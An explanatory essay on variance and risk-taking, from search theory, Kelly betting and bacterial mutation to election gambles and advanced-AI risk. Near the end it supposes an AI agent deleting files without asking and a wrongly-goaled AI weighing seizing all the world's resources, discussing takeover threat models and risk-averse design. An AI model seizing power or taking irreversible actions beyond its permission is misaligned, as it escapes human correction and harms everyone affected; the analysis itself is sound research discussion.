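For changes that average 35 units with a standard deviation of 5, the best of ten tries averages 42.7. With a standard deviation of 10, it averages 50.4. The gain over the average is proportional to the spread but rises slowly with the number of tries, so doubling the spread raises the best result more than going from ten tries to a hundred.

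The same arithmetic applies to research projects. If a company pays ten teams to solve the same problem and will use only the best solution, it should care much more about how good each team's solution could be than about how good it would be on average. Ten risky projects with twice the standard deviation of ten safe ones are the better choice unless their average is lower by more than 1.54 of the safe projects' standard deviations.

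Repeated tries also help the failing machine with five dials. The best random change has about a 0.6% chance of lifting its earnings from $45 a year to more than $100,000. An owner who can test 100 such changes, each starting from the original settings, has about a 45% chance of finding at least one that does.

### Which project to try first

Running every project at once can be expensive. The alternative is to try one, look at the result, and decide whether to pay for another. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) worked out the best order in which to try them.

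In Weitzman's example, a company wants a cheaper way to make a product and will use at most one new technology. The alpha technology costs 15 to develop and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. The omega technology costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The company should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, saves more on average, has a better worst case, and varies less.

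Weitzman's calculation includes delays and interest, but the result is the same without them. If the company starts with alpha, it will want to develop omega afterwards whatever alpha yields, because a one-in-five chance of 240 is worth the 20 it costs. It always pays for both projects, and its average profit is 75. If it starts with omega, one time in five it gets 240 and doesn't have to pay for alpha, which raises its average profit to 78.

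The general rule gives each project a reservation price, z, which is the fallback that would make it just worth paying for the project. Ignoring interest, z satisfies

cost = average amount by which the result exceeds z

where a result below z counts as zero. For alpha, 15 = 0.5 × (100 − z), so z is 70. For omega, 20 = 0.2 × (240 − z), so z is 140. The searcher tries the project with the highest reservation price first and stops when the best result so far exceeds the price of every untried project.

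Results below z do not affect z, so how badly a project might fail does not affect when to try it. More spread at the upper end of a project's possible results raises z. Among projects that either pay off or yield nothing, and have the same expected net gain, the one least likely to succeed should go first.

A less valuable project can be the right one to try first. The company would make 62.5 on average with alpha alone and 28 with omega alone, but it tries omega first because a failure there would cost only 20 and leave alpha available.

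### Keeping each part that works

So far, each try has either replaced the whole outcome or left it as it was. People can also keep the parts of a change that worked and discard the rest, which helps far more when many parameters have to be right.

If someone spins all five dials blindly, each has a one in ten chance of landing within tolerance. How long success takes depends on what the person can keep:

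| Method | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| All five dials must come right on the same spin | 100,000 |
| Spin one dial until it is right, then start on the next | 50 |
| Spin all the dials at once, and stop each one when it is right | about 22 |

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made this argument about the brain. Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, asked how an animal with a vast number of nerve cells could adapt to its surroundings by trial and error. If each of N variables has a probability p of becoming stable in any second, waiting for all of them at once takes about 1/pᴺ seconds on average, while settling them one after another takes N/p. For 1,000 variables with a probability of one half, the first figure is about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries and the second about 33 minutes. If all the variables search at the same time and each stays put once it is stable, the wait is about 11 seconds.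 (Ashby's own figures for the two short waits are 8 minutes and half a second, because of slips in the arithmetic.)

Blind trials that keep partial successes can reach a rare good state quickly, which is an answer to the rarity version of the fragility argument.

Two conditions have to hold, and the first is that the searcher can tell when one part is right before the whole works. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates this with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. Trying whole combinations would take 50 billion billion attempts on average, but if a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, opening the safe takes about 500. The failing five-dial machine gives a weak signal, because correcting the first dial adds only about $300 to its yearly earnings.

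A part that is right must also stay right while the others change. Ashby (1960), in *Adaptation in Iterated and Serial Systems*, gives the example of learning to drive. A beginner can practise steering on an empty road without thinking about the gears, but a sharp corner in traffic involves steering, speed and gears together. When one part of a system affects another, Ashby says, the whole takes about twice as long to adapt if the second part only has to wait for the first to settle. Adaptation may take almost indefinitely long if the first part keeps disturbing the second even after settling.

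Simon's story of two watchmakers shows how a designer can meet these conditions. Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers often phone and interrupt them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so an interruption destroys only the unit he is working on. If each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. An exact count of the steps gives about 2,000 times.

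Hora's method takes 1,110 steps instead of 1,000, because he also has to put the units together. If interruptions came less often than about once in 5,000 steps, Tempus would be faster.

### How large the steps should be

When the parameters affect one another and can't be tested separately, a searcher can still make small random changes to all of them at once, keep the new settings if the outcome is better, and go back if it is worse. Engineers use this method to improve designs, and it is the simplest of a family called evolution strategies. The searcher has to decide how large the random changes should be.

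The German engineer Ingo Rechenberg proposed a rule of thumb for making the steps larger when more than a fifth of the tries succeed and smaller when fewer do. *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (2013) credits Luc Devroye, and Schumer and Steiglitz, with arriving at similar methods independently.

The theory behind the rule uses Fisher's geometry, in which the outcome depends only on the distance d to the best point. (Engineers usually turn the picture upside down and speak of reaching the bottom of a bowl.) Suppose each try changes every one of n parameters by a separate normal amount with standard deviation s, and let a = s × n/d. When n is large, *The Quantum Sphere* (2026) gives formulas equivalent to

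chance of success = 1 − Φ(a/2)

average fall in distance = (d/n) × [a × φ(a/2) − (a²/2) × (1 − Φ(a/2))]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The first formula is Fisher's chance of improvement in different symbols. The second counts failed tries as zero, because the searcher goes back. Progress is fastest when a is 1.224, and 27% of tries then succeed.

For a machine with 100 dials, each 10 degrees off, the formulas give:

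| Typical turn per dial | Tries that succeed | Average fall in distance per try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 degrees | 48% | 0.04% |
| 0.5 degrees | 40% | 0.14% |
| 1.2 degrees | 27% | 0.20% |
| 1.7 degrees | 20% | 0.19% |
| 5 degrees | 0.6% | 0.01% |

Very small steps often succeed but achieve little, and large ones almost always fail. The best length for the whole step is about 1.2 times the typical miss. Natural adaptation is fastest with larger mutations than this, because a population loses most small improvements by chance, while the searcher keeps every improvement.

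The best value of s is 1.224 × d/n, so it halves if the distance d halves or if the number of parameters n doubles at the same distance. The searcher usually knows neither the distance nor how many parameters matter. But as the system gets closer to its best point, steps of the old size succeed less often, and the rule shrinks them.

On the bowl, 27% would be a better target than 20%, though aiming for 20% slows progress by only about 7%. *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) explains the 20% target as a compromise between the bowl and a second test problem, in which good settings lie along a corridor.

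If the step size is always ideal, halving the distance takes about 3.4 tries per parameter, or roughly 340 tries for 100 parameters and 34,000 for 10,000. The number of tries grows in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas the chance that a blind redraw succeeds shrinks exponentially. However, the rule can lead to the top of a low peak. Every large step from there may fail, so the steps shrink and the search never leaves.

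### Bacteria that mutate faster

In bacteria, a higher mutation rate causes more random genetic changes. A single cell cannot undo a harmful mutation, but the population can recover because the damaged cell's descendants die out and other cells replace them.

By 50,000 generations, bacteria with a mutation rate about 100 times the normal one had taken over six of the twelve populations in Lenski's experiment. These bacteria had lost genes that repair DNA or prevent damage to it. *Changing Mutation Rates*, on the experiment's website, explains how they could spread although most mutations with any effect are harmful. The ancestor produced only about one mutation in every 2,000 copies of its genome. At 100 times that rate, about 19 copies in 20 still have no new mutation, so the higher rate lowers fitness by only about 1%.

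At any time, perhaps one cell in 2,000 was a fast mutator of this kind. Each was 100 times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next successful mutation, so together they had about a 5% chance of producing it. Because these bacteria reproduce without sex, the faulty repair gene spreads along with any helpful mutation that arises in the same cell. After 14 successful mutations had spread, it was more likely than not that a fast mutator had produced at least one of them.

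The advantage of a high mutation rate shrinks as a population adapts and helpful mutations become rarer. *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population reflect tension between adaptation and genetic load* (Wielgoss et al., 2013) describes a population in which a mutation had raised the rate about 150-fold. Two separate lineages later acquired mutations that cut the rate by 40–60%. The bacteria still mutated much faster than their ancestor, which makes sense if they still had some room to improve.

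*Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* reports a similar change in *E. coli* forced to tolerate more and more ethanol. Some lineages developed high mutation rates, which fell quickly during periods when the ethanol concentration stayed constant.

These observations don't show whether the high mutation rates themselves sped up adaptation. In *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) tested this by engineering strains with four different mutation rates and letting them evolve for 3,000 generations. Modest increases helped, but some of the populations with the highest rate adapted less well, and their mutation rates fell. One likely reason is that selection in bacteria acts on whole genomes, so it cannot keep a helpful mutation while discarding a harmful one in the same cell.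 The population can therefore only partly undo bad results.

Selection also removes only the failures that show up in the current environment. Giraud and colleagues (2001), in *Costs and benefits of high mutation rates*, put *E. coli* into the guts of mice. A high mutation rate helped at first because the bacteria adapted faster, but the benefit disappeared once they had adapted. The fast mutators also collected mutations that were harmless in the gut but often harmful elsewhere, and they competed less well when they had to move to a new mouse.

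A high mutation rate does not always do much harm. *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria* (Ramiro, Durão and colleagues, 2020) describes bacterial lineages in the mouse gut with mutation rates up to 1,000 times normal. They coexisted with slower-mutating lineages for more than 1,000 generations, and some carried more than 600 mutations. The paper's simulations fit the data if the typical harmful mutation lowers fitness by no more than 0.01% per generation.

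### When the benefit disappears

With only one try, there are no other results to choose from, so the expected result is the mean, however wide the spread. Someone who can make only one final change may still be able to practise on a copy, such as a second machine of the same type, but this helps only if the copy behaves like the original.

Slow feedback has much the same effect. If it takes a year to find out whether a dial is right, the 22 rounds of spins take 22 years, and the best settings may have changed by then.

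Noisy feedback makes people keep the wrong results. Suppose an owner tests ten changes and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores had no errors, that change would on average be 1.54σ above the mean, where σ is the standard deviation of the changes' true values. If the errors are as large as the real differences between the changes, its true value averages only 1.09σ above the mean. If the errors are three times as large, its true value averages 0.49σ above the mean, although its score averages 4.9σ above. Most of the randomly altered language models that Gröger and colleagues selected lost their lead on new questions.

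Many tries also help less if they tend to fail together. If half the variance in the results comes from a cause that all ten tries share, the best of them averages 1.09σ above the mean. If the shared cause accounts for 90% of the variance, that average falls to 0.49σ. Ten research teams that all rely on the same faulty measurement therefore do little better than one team.

Weitzman's rule, too, assumes the projects are independent. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) adapts the rule by updating the probabilities and recalculating the reservation prices after each result, so a failure can lower the priority of similar projects.

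Irreversible loss is the most serious problem, because its probability grows with every try. Suppose each test of the machine has a 1% chance of wrecking it for good. The machine has a 90% chance of surviving ten tests but only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred, while the best result rises, on average, only from 1.54σ to 2.51σ above the mean. If the changes average 35 units a day with a standard deviation of 10, planning ten tests gives an expected output of about 45.6 units a day, compared with about 22 for a hundred. Ten is about the best number to plan in this example.

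Weitzman notes that the search model can include such accidents. If developing omega had more than about a 13.5% chance of a disaster that also destroyed the savings from alpha, the company should develop alpha first. So how badly a project can fail does affect the order if the failure also destroys the other options.

### Favourable bets that end in ruin

An irreversible loss can ruin someone even when every bet is favourable. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) considers a gambler who gets tips over an unreliable wire and can bet at even odds. If the tips are right more than half the time, staking everything on every bet gives the highest expected capital. But a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing, and a gambler who keeps betting indefinitely is certain to lose eventually.

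Kelly's alternative is to bet a fixed share of the current capital, chosen to maximise its long-run rate of growth. If each bet wins with probability p, a gambler who stakes a share f has a growth rate of

p × log(1 + f) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

This is highest when f = 2p − 1, a formula now known as the Kelly criterion. With a 60% chance of winning, the best share is 20%. These are the results of 300 such bets for a gambler who starts with $100:

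| Share staked on each bet | Median result | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9,100 | $38,000 |
| 20% | $42,000 | $13 million |
| 50% | less than one cent | $260 trillion |
| 100% | nothing | over 10²⁵ dollars |

The average result rises with the share staked because of a few very lucky series of wins. The median rises at first and then collapses, and a gambler who always stakes more than about 39% can expect to lose almost everything in the long run. Someone who loses half their money needs a 100% gain to recover it, so large losses are hard to undo even when some money is left to bet.

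This is consistent with the case for bold play at roulette because roulette bets are unfavourable, while Kelly's gambler has favourable bets and needs money left to keep making them.

Kelly also describes a case in which staking everything is right. Suppose the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, because he will have another dollar to bet next week even if he loses.

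## How have these arguments been used about politics and advanced AI?

In the 2016 American presidential election, some opponents of Donald Trump feared that electing him could cause a loss from which the country could not recover. One of his best-known defenders thought such a loss was almost certain unless he won.

### The microwave and the cockpit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against Trump on Facebook before the 2016 US presidential election. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Politics* (Messerly, 2016) quotes him at length.

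Yudkowsky thought that most countries are worse off than the United States, whose condition depends on careful work that can easily fail. He compared random political change to rearranging the circuits in an ageing microwave at random, which will make it work a lot worse. His example was Venezuela, which he said had been one of South America's fastest-growing economies before it elected an impulsive populist. Other people, he said, think that things normally go well, so when a country is in trouble, something unusual must be the cause. On that view, almost any change might help, as hitting a faulty microwave might shake a loose part back into place.

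Which view applies depends on whether the system tends to return to a good state. Hitting a faulty microwave can fix it if one part is loose and the rest are firmly in place. If the microwave works only because someone keeps adjusting it, hitting it is much more likely to do damage.

*Yudkowsky vs Trump*, by the LessWrong user MrMind, separates Yudkowsky's case into two arguments. The first is that a disruptive president is a high-variance choice, and most large departures from the status quo are disasters. According to MrMind, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued much the same. The second, more specific argument is that Trump lacked the skill to manage relations between nuclear powers. Hoffman (2016), in *2016 election endorsements and decisions*, gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who invaded Kuwait partly because he misunderstood the United States as saying that it did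 not care. A president who is careless about which allies he will defend could cause a similar mistake.

The second argument is about the average result, not the spread. Someone who accepts it has a reason to oppose the candidate even if random changes to the country would usually help.

One commenter on MrMind's post made the opposing case that if the state of a country is a random number between 0 and 10, and is now at 1, most random changes will improve it. Another replied that a single number doesn't show how many different things have to go right in a society.

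The two commenters made different assumptions about how the number arises. If a fresh draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, it has a 90% chance of exceeding 1. But if the country has ten features, each drawn independently in that way, and does only as well as its worst one, the chance falls to 35%.

An election also leaves most laws, companies and local governments in place, so it is more like a nudge than a redraw. The size of the nudge depends on how much existing institutions restrain a president. Yudkowsky expected little restraint, because officials tend to give in to populist strongmen surprisingly fast.

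A Trump supporter in the same discussion made a different objection. He agreed that Hillary Clinton would have been better for world prosperity, but said that his side wanted American prosperity, and he thought Trump was less likely to get into a conflict with Russia. In Fisher's terms, he was measuring distance from a different best point, and a change that moves a country away from one person's best point can move it closer to another's.

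Michael Anton, a conservative writer who later worked in Trump's administration, made the best-known argument for taking the risk. He wrote "The Flight 93 Election" in two days in August 2016 and published it under a pseudonym that September, as he recalls in RealClearBooks' *The Flight 93 Election* (2019). The title refers to the plane that crashed in a field on 11 September 2001 after its passengers fought the hijackers. Everyone on board died, but the plane did not reach the hijackers' target. Democracy Chronicles' *How the War on Terror Undermined American Democracy* quotes Anton's central line, "charge the cockpit or you die". Anton also compared a Clinton presidency to Russian roulette with a semi-automatic pistol, which always fires, and wrote that with Trump, voters could at least spin the cylinder.

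Suppose the republic either survives or is lost for good. An unpredictable candidate who offers an 80% chance of survival is a bad choice if the familiar candidate offers 95%, but one who offers even 5% is a better choice if the familiar candidate offers 2%. Attitudes to risk don't affect this choice, because only the chance of survival counts. Anton and Yudkowsky could both accept this arithmetic. They mainly disagree about how likely the republic is to survive if nothing changes.

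Anton defended his pessimism in *Restatement on Flight 93*, published in the Claremont Review of Books. He argued that unelected officials and a managerial class already held most of the power, and that a Clinton victory would make their triumph irreversible. He wrote that the electorate was becoming less favourable to Republicans every four years, mainly because of mass immigration, so if they could not win in 2016, they had little hope of winning later. He said he would be overjoyed to read a convincing account of why things were not that bad.

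He also thought the gamble was smaller than critics claimed. He described Trump's programme of secure borders, economic nationalism and fewer foreign wars as moderate, and said that people who worried about Trump having the nuclear codes misunderstood how nuclear command works.

Hoffman shared some of Anton's pessimism but reached the opposite conclusion. He called the system corrupt but said it had not collapsed yet. He thought people could do useful work for many years even in a decaying system, and he wanted to use that time to build something better. Someone who expects the present order to fail can therefore still oppose a gamble, if it will fail slowly and they can make good use of the time before it does.

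Anton's claim of irreversibility is easier to check. Claremont Review of Books' *The Finger in the Dike Election*, a review of his 2020 book, reports his view that a Democratic victory in 2020 would in practice shut conservatives out of national power for good. The Democrats won that year, but the Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2024. Yudkowsky's warning is harder to test because it concerned a risk, and because nobody knows how a Clinton presidency would have gone. Trump's first term ended without a nuclear war, but someone who gave catastrophe a 5% chance would still expect to see none 19 times in 20.

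Both parties came to describe elections as last chances. Law & Liberty quotes Joe Biden calling Trump an "existential threat to America" and the Democrat Beto O'Rourke warning that keeping him in office would end American democracy. If each side believes that a single loss would be permanent, each has a reason to take risks it would otherwise reject.

Alexander wrote in *ACX Endorses Harris, Oliver, Or Stein* (2024) that he mostly stood by his 2016 reasoning but now considered authoritarianism the strongest argument against Trump. He feared a gradual decline in which each president breaks a few more norms than the last. This argument concerns the direction of change, so it does not depend on variance. He took seriously the reply that Democrats were doing similar damage less visibly, through pressure on social media companies and control of institutions, but he thought open attacks on the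 rules were more urgent.

### Is humanity below the threshold?

People who worry about advanced AI similarly disagree about what will happen by default. Many fear that developers will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, before anyone knows how to make it safe. If its goals conflict with human interests, it could kill everyone or take permanent control.

Some people on forums such as LessWrong argue that high-variance actions, such as an untested research programme or a sudden change in government policy, make sense only if humanity is below a survival threshold. They reason that humanity survives if its preparations are good enough when superintelligence arrives, so by the threshold formula more variance helps only if those preparations are on course to fall short.

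An action might be equally likely to raise or lower x, the measure of humanity's advantage, by 1. On the logistic curve, that action would raise a 20% chance of survival to 24% on average and lower an 80% chance to 76%. Two people who agree about the action's effect on x can therefore disagree about whether to take it, if they start from different estimates of the chance of survival.

The same reasoning is common in business. The investor Paul Graham (2015) divides startups into "default alive" and "default dead". A startup is default alive if it will become profitable before its money runs out, assuming its costs stay constant and its revenue keeps growing at the recent rate. A default dead startup will go bankrupt if it carries on as before, so a risky new product may be its best hope.

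The comparison between startups and humanity is weak. When a startup fails, its founders can start another, and investors who own shares in a hundred startups can do well if a few succeed. Humanity can't try again after extinction, and there are no other planets of people whose success could make up for the loss. These differences make it much more harmful to believe mistakenly that humanity is below the threshold, though they don't change the threshold formula.

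The default is also harder to estimate. Graham's test uses a company's costs, revenue and bank balance, but an estimate for humanity has to include what other people will do, such as whether governments will respond as the danger becomes clearer. Someone who assumes everyone else will carry on as before may conclude too quickly that only a desperate gamble can help.

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) describe another difficulty, the unilateralist's curse, which arises when many groups can each act alone. If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful action beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. The group that acts is likely to be the one that most overestimated the benefits. A group that believes humanity is losing should therefore ask why others with the same information have held back.

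### Dignity and outs

Yudkowsky thinks that humanity is far below the threshold. But in an April Fools' Day 2022 post, usually known as "Death with Dignity", he advised against desperate gambles. He proposed that people who expect to fail should try to help humanity "die with dignity" by improving its chances, even if they remain very small.

He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. Each doubling of the odds earns one point. In his example, a project that "doubles humanity's chance of survival from 0% to 0%" still earns a point, because both figures are tiny chances rounded down. On the ordinary probability scale, this progress is almost invisible, and people may give up or look for something more dramatic.

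The log-odds scale also makes gambling less attractive. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of survival, and an action is equally likely to double the odds or halve them. The chance becomes about 2% or about 0.5%, an average of 1.24%, so someone who wants only to maximise the chance of survival should take the action. But it adds one point of dignity if it works and subtracts one if it fails, so the average change in dignity is zero.

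The log-odds scale discourages variance-seeking only if people award the points after they learn how the action turned out. If they award them beforehand, using the average chance of 1.24%, the gamble earns about a third of a point.

Yudkowsky mainly worried about how people reason when they are losing. They may find a plan that would work if some convenient assumption were true, and act as though it were true. If a plan needs three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being right, it has a one in 1,000 chance of working. Someone who assumes all three has stopped planning for the world they probably live in. He also warned that people who feel desperate are prone to unethical schemes that would not even work.

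The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish replied a few days later in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In card games, an out is a card that would let a losing player win. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless one of two cards is on top of a 40-card deck. The chance is only 5%, but the player should prepare for one of those cards, because nothing they do now will matter otherwise. Ladish thought this was a better way to think about small chances because it keeps attention on winning.

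Playing to an out resembles the conditional reasoning that Yudkowsky warned about, but the card player has good reasons for it. The player knows that the two winning cards exist and how likely they are to come. Preparing for them also does no harm, because the player would lose with any other card anyway.

The objection to Ladish's comparison is that people facing AI risk have none of these advantages. Nobody has a list of the events that would save humanity, so people have to guess the outs. Harmful plans are also easier to find than good ones, for the same reason that most random changes to a finely tuned machine make it worse. For example, a public campaign built around a weak argument could make it harder for better campaigns to get a hearing. Even if humanity has only a 10% chance of survival, a bad plan can lower it to 5%.

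The two views can lead to the same action. Having workable policies ready in case a government becomes interested in AI safety is a way of playing to an out, which means acting on the chance of an unlikely event that would make success possible. It also improves the odds of a good outcome if the government never becomes interested. The views lead to different actions when a plan helps only in one unlikely future and does harm in the others. The choice then depends on how well the planner knows the probabilities.

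### How wrong can an AI's values be?

In the 2016 posts that Messerly quotes, Yudkowsky compared the fragility of a country to the fragility of an AI's goals. He wrote that AIs with random goals would not turn out all right, and neither would AIs that someone had tried to make good but got wrong "in any of a dozen ways".

The first claim is a rarity argument. Among all the goals an AI could have, very few involve anything people care about. But developers do not pick goals at random, so the second claim matters more.

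Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that human values have many parts and that losing just one of them could make the future almost worthless. One of his examples is an AI that has every human value except the desire to avoid boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it forever, and the future would then contain almost none of what people now value about being alive.

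The claim depends on what kind of error the AI's values contain and on how hard it pursues them. Suppose a good future needs ten things, and its value is the geometric mean of their amounts, which is the tenth root of their product. If an AI has 100 units of resources to divide among them, the best plan is to put 10 units into each, for a value of 10.

| What the AI does | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
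| Puts 20% too much into five things and 20% too little into the others | 9.8 | 2% |
| Ignores one thing, and moves one of its 10 units to the others | 9.99 | under 0.1% |
| Ignores one thing, and moves all 10 of its units to the others | 0 | 100% |

In the first row, the AI's goal includes all ten things but weights them slightly wrong, and little value is lost even if the AI optimises perfectly. In the other rows, the goal leaves out one thing completely. This omission does almost no harm while the AI makes only small changes, but it destroys all the value once the AI has enough power to move all the resources. If the total value were the sum of the ten things instead of their product, even the last plan would lose nothing.

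A random error would rarely do so much damage. If someone shifted resources among the ten things at random, the forgotten one would be as likely to gain as to lose. An optimiser takes resources from it every time, because it can always use them for one of the other nine. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the general point in 2014 that a system that optimises only some of the variables that matter will often push the others to extreme values.

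Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about several features of the world that compete for resources, but gives an AI a goal that mentions only some of them. Under fairly broad conditions, the person eventually ends up worse off, however much the AI helped at first. They also found that the person can avoid this by updating the AI's goal as it works. Value fragility is therefore most dangerous when nobody can correct the AI after seeing the early results.

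Katja Grace (2022) challenged the claim in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She argued that an AI's values might differ slightly from human values, as people's values differ from each other's, without causing a catastrophe. She also argued that AI systems can learn complicated things accurately. A human face has many features that have to be right, and someone trying to list them all might miss one. But programs that learn from photographs generate convincing faces without leaving out features such as the nose.

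This is good evidence that learning from examples can capture a target with many parts. It is weaker evidence about optimisation, because the programs produce typical faces and do not search for the most face-like image possible. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune (2015) ran a search of that kind on systems trained to recognise objects. Although the systems were reliable on ordinary photographs, the search found images that they classified with over 99% confidence but that looked to people like static or abstract patterns.

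Whether the result applies to an AI's values depends on how the AI uses them. Grace's argument is much stronger for an AI that mostly does what a good person would typically do, because that resembles the face generator. An AI that searches through every possible future for the one its values rank highest resembles the search for fooling images.

In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked what value fragility would imply about human beings. People's values differ, and would probably still differ after long reflection. If any small difference is disastrous under strong optimisation, a future shaped completely by another person, even a kind and sensible one, could also be nearly worthless by your standards. Anyone who finds this hard to believe has a reason to doubt that value is so fragile. Accepting it is a reason to worry about any person or group with that much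 power, as well as about AI.

The result for AI therefore depends on whether training leaves something out or only gets the proportions wrong, and on whether anyone can still correct the system once it is powerful. *No Easy Eutopia* treats the value of the future as a product of several factors and raises the same question about human mistakes.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Some opponents of building superintelligence compare it to playing Russian roulette with all of humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom argues that building it is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

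Bostrom thinks that humanity is like a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during an operation but will die soon without one, rather than a healthy person playing Russian roulette, who risks a long life for nothing. He reasons that about 170,000 people die every day and that everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. Superintelligence might cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

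His calculation takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which here means that only the interests of people who already exist count. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises their life expectancy if

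(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. In this model, launching is the option with more spread, but its average is also far higher. At a 50% risk of extinction, the average is 700 years, against 40. A fairly cautious person could agree. If we treat both lifespans as certain and use the risk function r(p) = p², the acceptable risk falls only to 83%.

The result depends much more on how long and how valuable the extra life would be. If superintelligence added only 20 years, and life was no better than before, the limit would be 33%. If people valued each year 3% less than the year before, the limit with 1,400 years would be about 44%, because most of the extra life would come in years they valued little.

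Bostrom does not conclude that developers should always launch at once. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. Ignoring discounting and the small death rate that remains after a successful launch, waiting is worthwhile as long as

yearly rise in the chance of success > yearly death rate × present chance of success

With an average of 40 years left, the death rate is 2.5% a year. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and researchers can cut it by 10% each year, they should wait about nine years, until it has fallen to about 19%. If they can cut it by only 1% a year, they should launch immediately because waiting achieves too little. If they can cut it by 90% a year, waiting less than two years is enough. Bostrom also finds that very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch. Under many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly until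 the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The most important objection is that the model gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing. Bostrom says that he chose the person-affecting view from among several and leaves another for future work. He also notes that his 2003 paper showed that very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delay lowers the risk of extinction.

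Under the waiting rule, the best delay is much longer if humanity's survival is what counts. The harm from waiting is then the chance that something else destroys humanity first, rather than the individual deaths in the meantime. If that chance is 0.1% a year, and researchers can cut a 50% risk from AI by a tenth each year, as in the nine-year case, they should wait about 38 years, until the risk is below 1%.

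Another objection is that a patient chooses surgery for himself, while a company or government that launched superintelligence would be choosing for everyone. An elderly person with a serious illness has much to gain from an early launch, but a healthy child can wait longer for a safer one. Some people would not want to live for 1,400 years, and others would accept an ordinary lifespan if it kept their grandchildren safe. An average across the population hides these differences. Pettigrew's roped climbers face the same problem, since a fall would injure the cautious ones as well as those who wanted to go on.

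The surgery comparison also assumes that no gentler treatment exists. Ordinary medical research, or AI designed for narrow scientific tasks, might extend life without superintelligence. If such methods could raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 200, the acceptable risk in the simple model would fall from 97% to 86%. That is still very high, so this objection alone barely changes the conclusion unless the gain from superintelligence is also much smaller than Bostrom assumes.

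Bostrom's argument has the same structure as Anton's, since both rest on the premise that the status quo is fatal. Bostrom's premise is much easier to establish for individuals, because everyone now alive will die without some great medical advance. It does not hold for humanity as a whole, which has survived the death of every earlier generation.

### Designing AI to avoid variance

The same trade-off arises on a smaller scale whenever an AI system acts for someone. Suppose an AI agent is tidying a company's files and finds a folder that looks unused. Deleting it would save an hour of work, but there is a 1% chance that it contains records that would take 50 hours to replace, so deletion saves half an hour on average. A cautious agent would still ask first, even though asking takes ten minutes of somebody's time and saves less on average if that person is too busy to check and says to leave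 the folder alone.

Anthropic has written a constitution that describes how its AI model Claude should behave. In an early version, which became public in late 2025, Anthropic told Claude to prefer cautious actions, other things being equal, and to accept a worse expected outcome in return for lower variance, especially in new or unclear situations. In the version it published in January 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to keep a very strong default towards conventional, expected behaviour.

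One reason for such caution is that Claude's mistakes are not independent. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so copies tend to make the same choice in similar situations. When many human assistants each take a small gamble, their good and bad luck largely cancel out, but copies of an AI that gamble on the same mistaken belief can all lose together.

Even when the instruction works as intended, the agent will pass up some actions that would have helped on average. The instruction can also conflict with how developers train AI systems. A system that gets full credit for passing a test and none for a near miss faces a threshold, so it has an incentive to try something reckless when it is about to fail. A developer who wants a cautious agent therefore needs to reward a safe partial result, or an honest report of failure, more than a failed gamble.

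Forethought proposed in 2026 that developers make AIs risk-averse, which could make even an AI with the wrong goals safer. If such an AI valued resources in proportion to the square root of the amount it had, it would prefer a guaranteed 5% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of seizing all of them.
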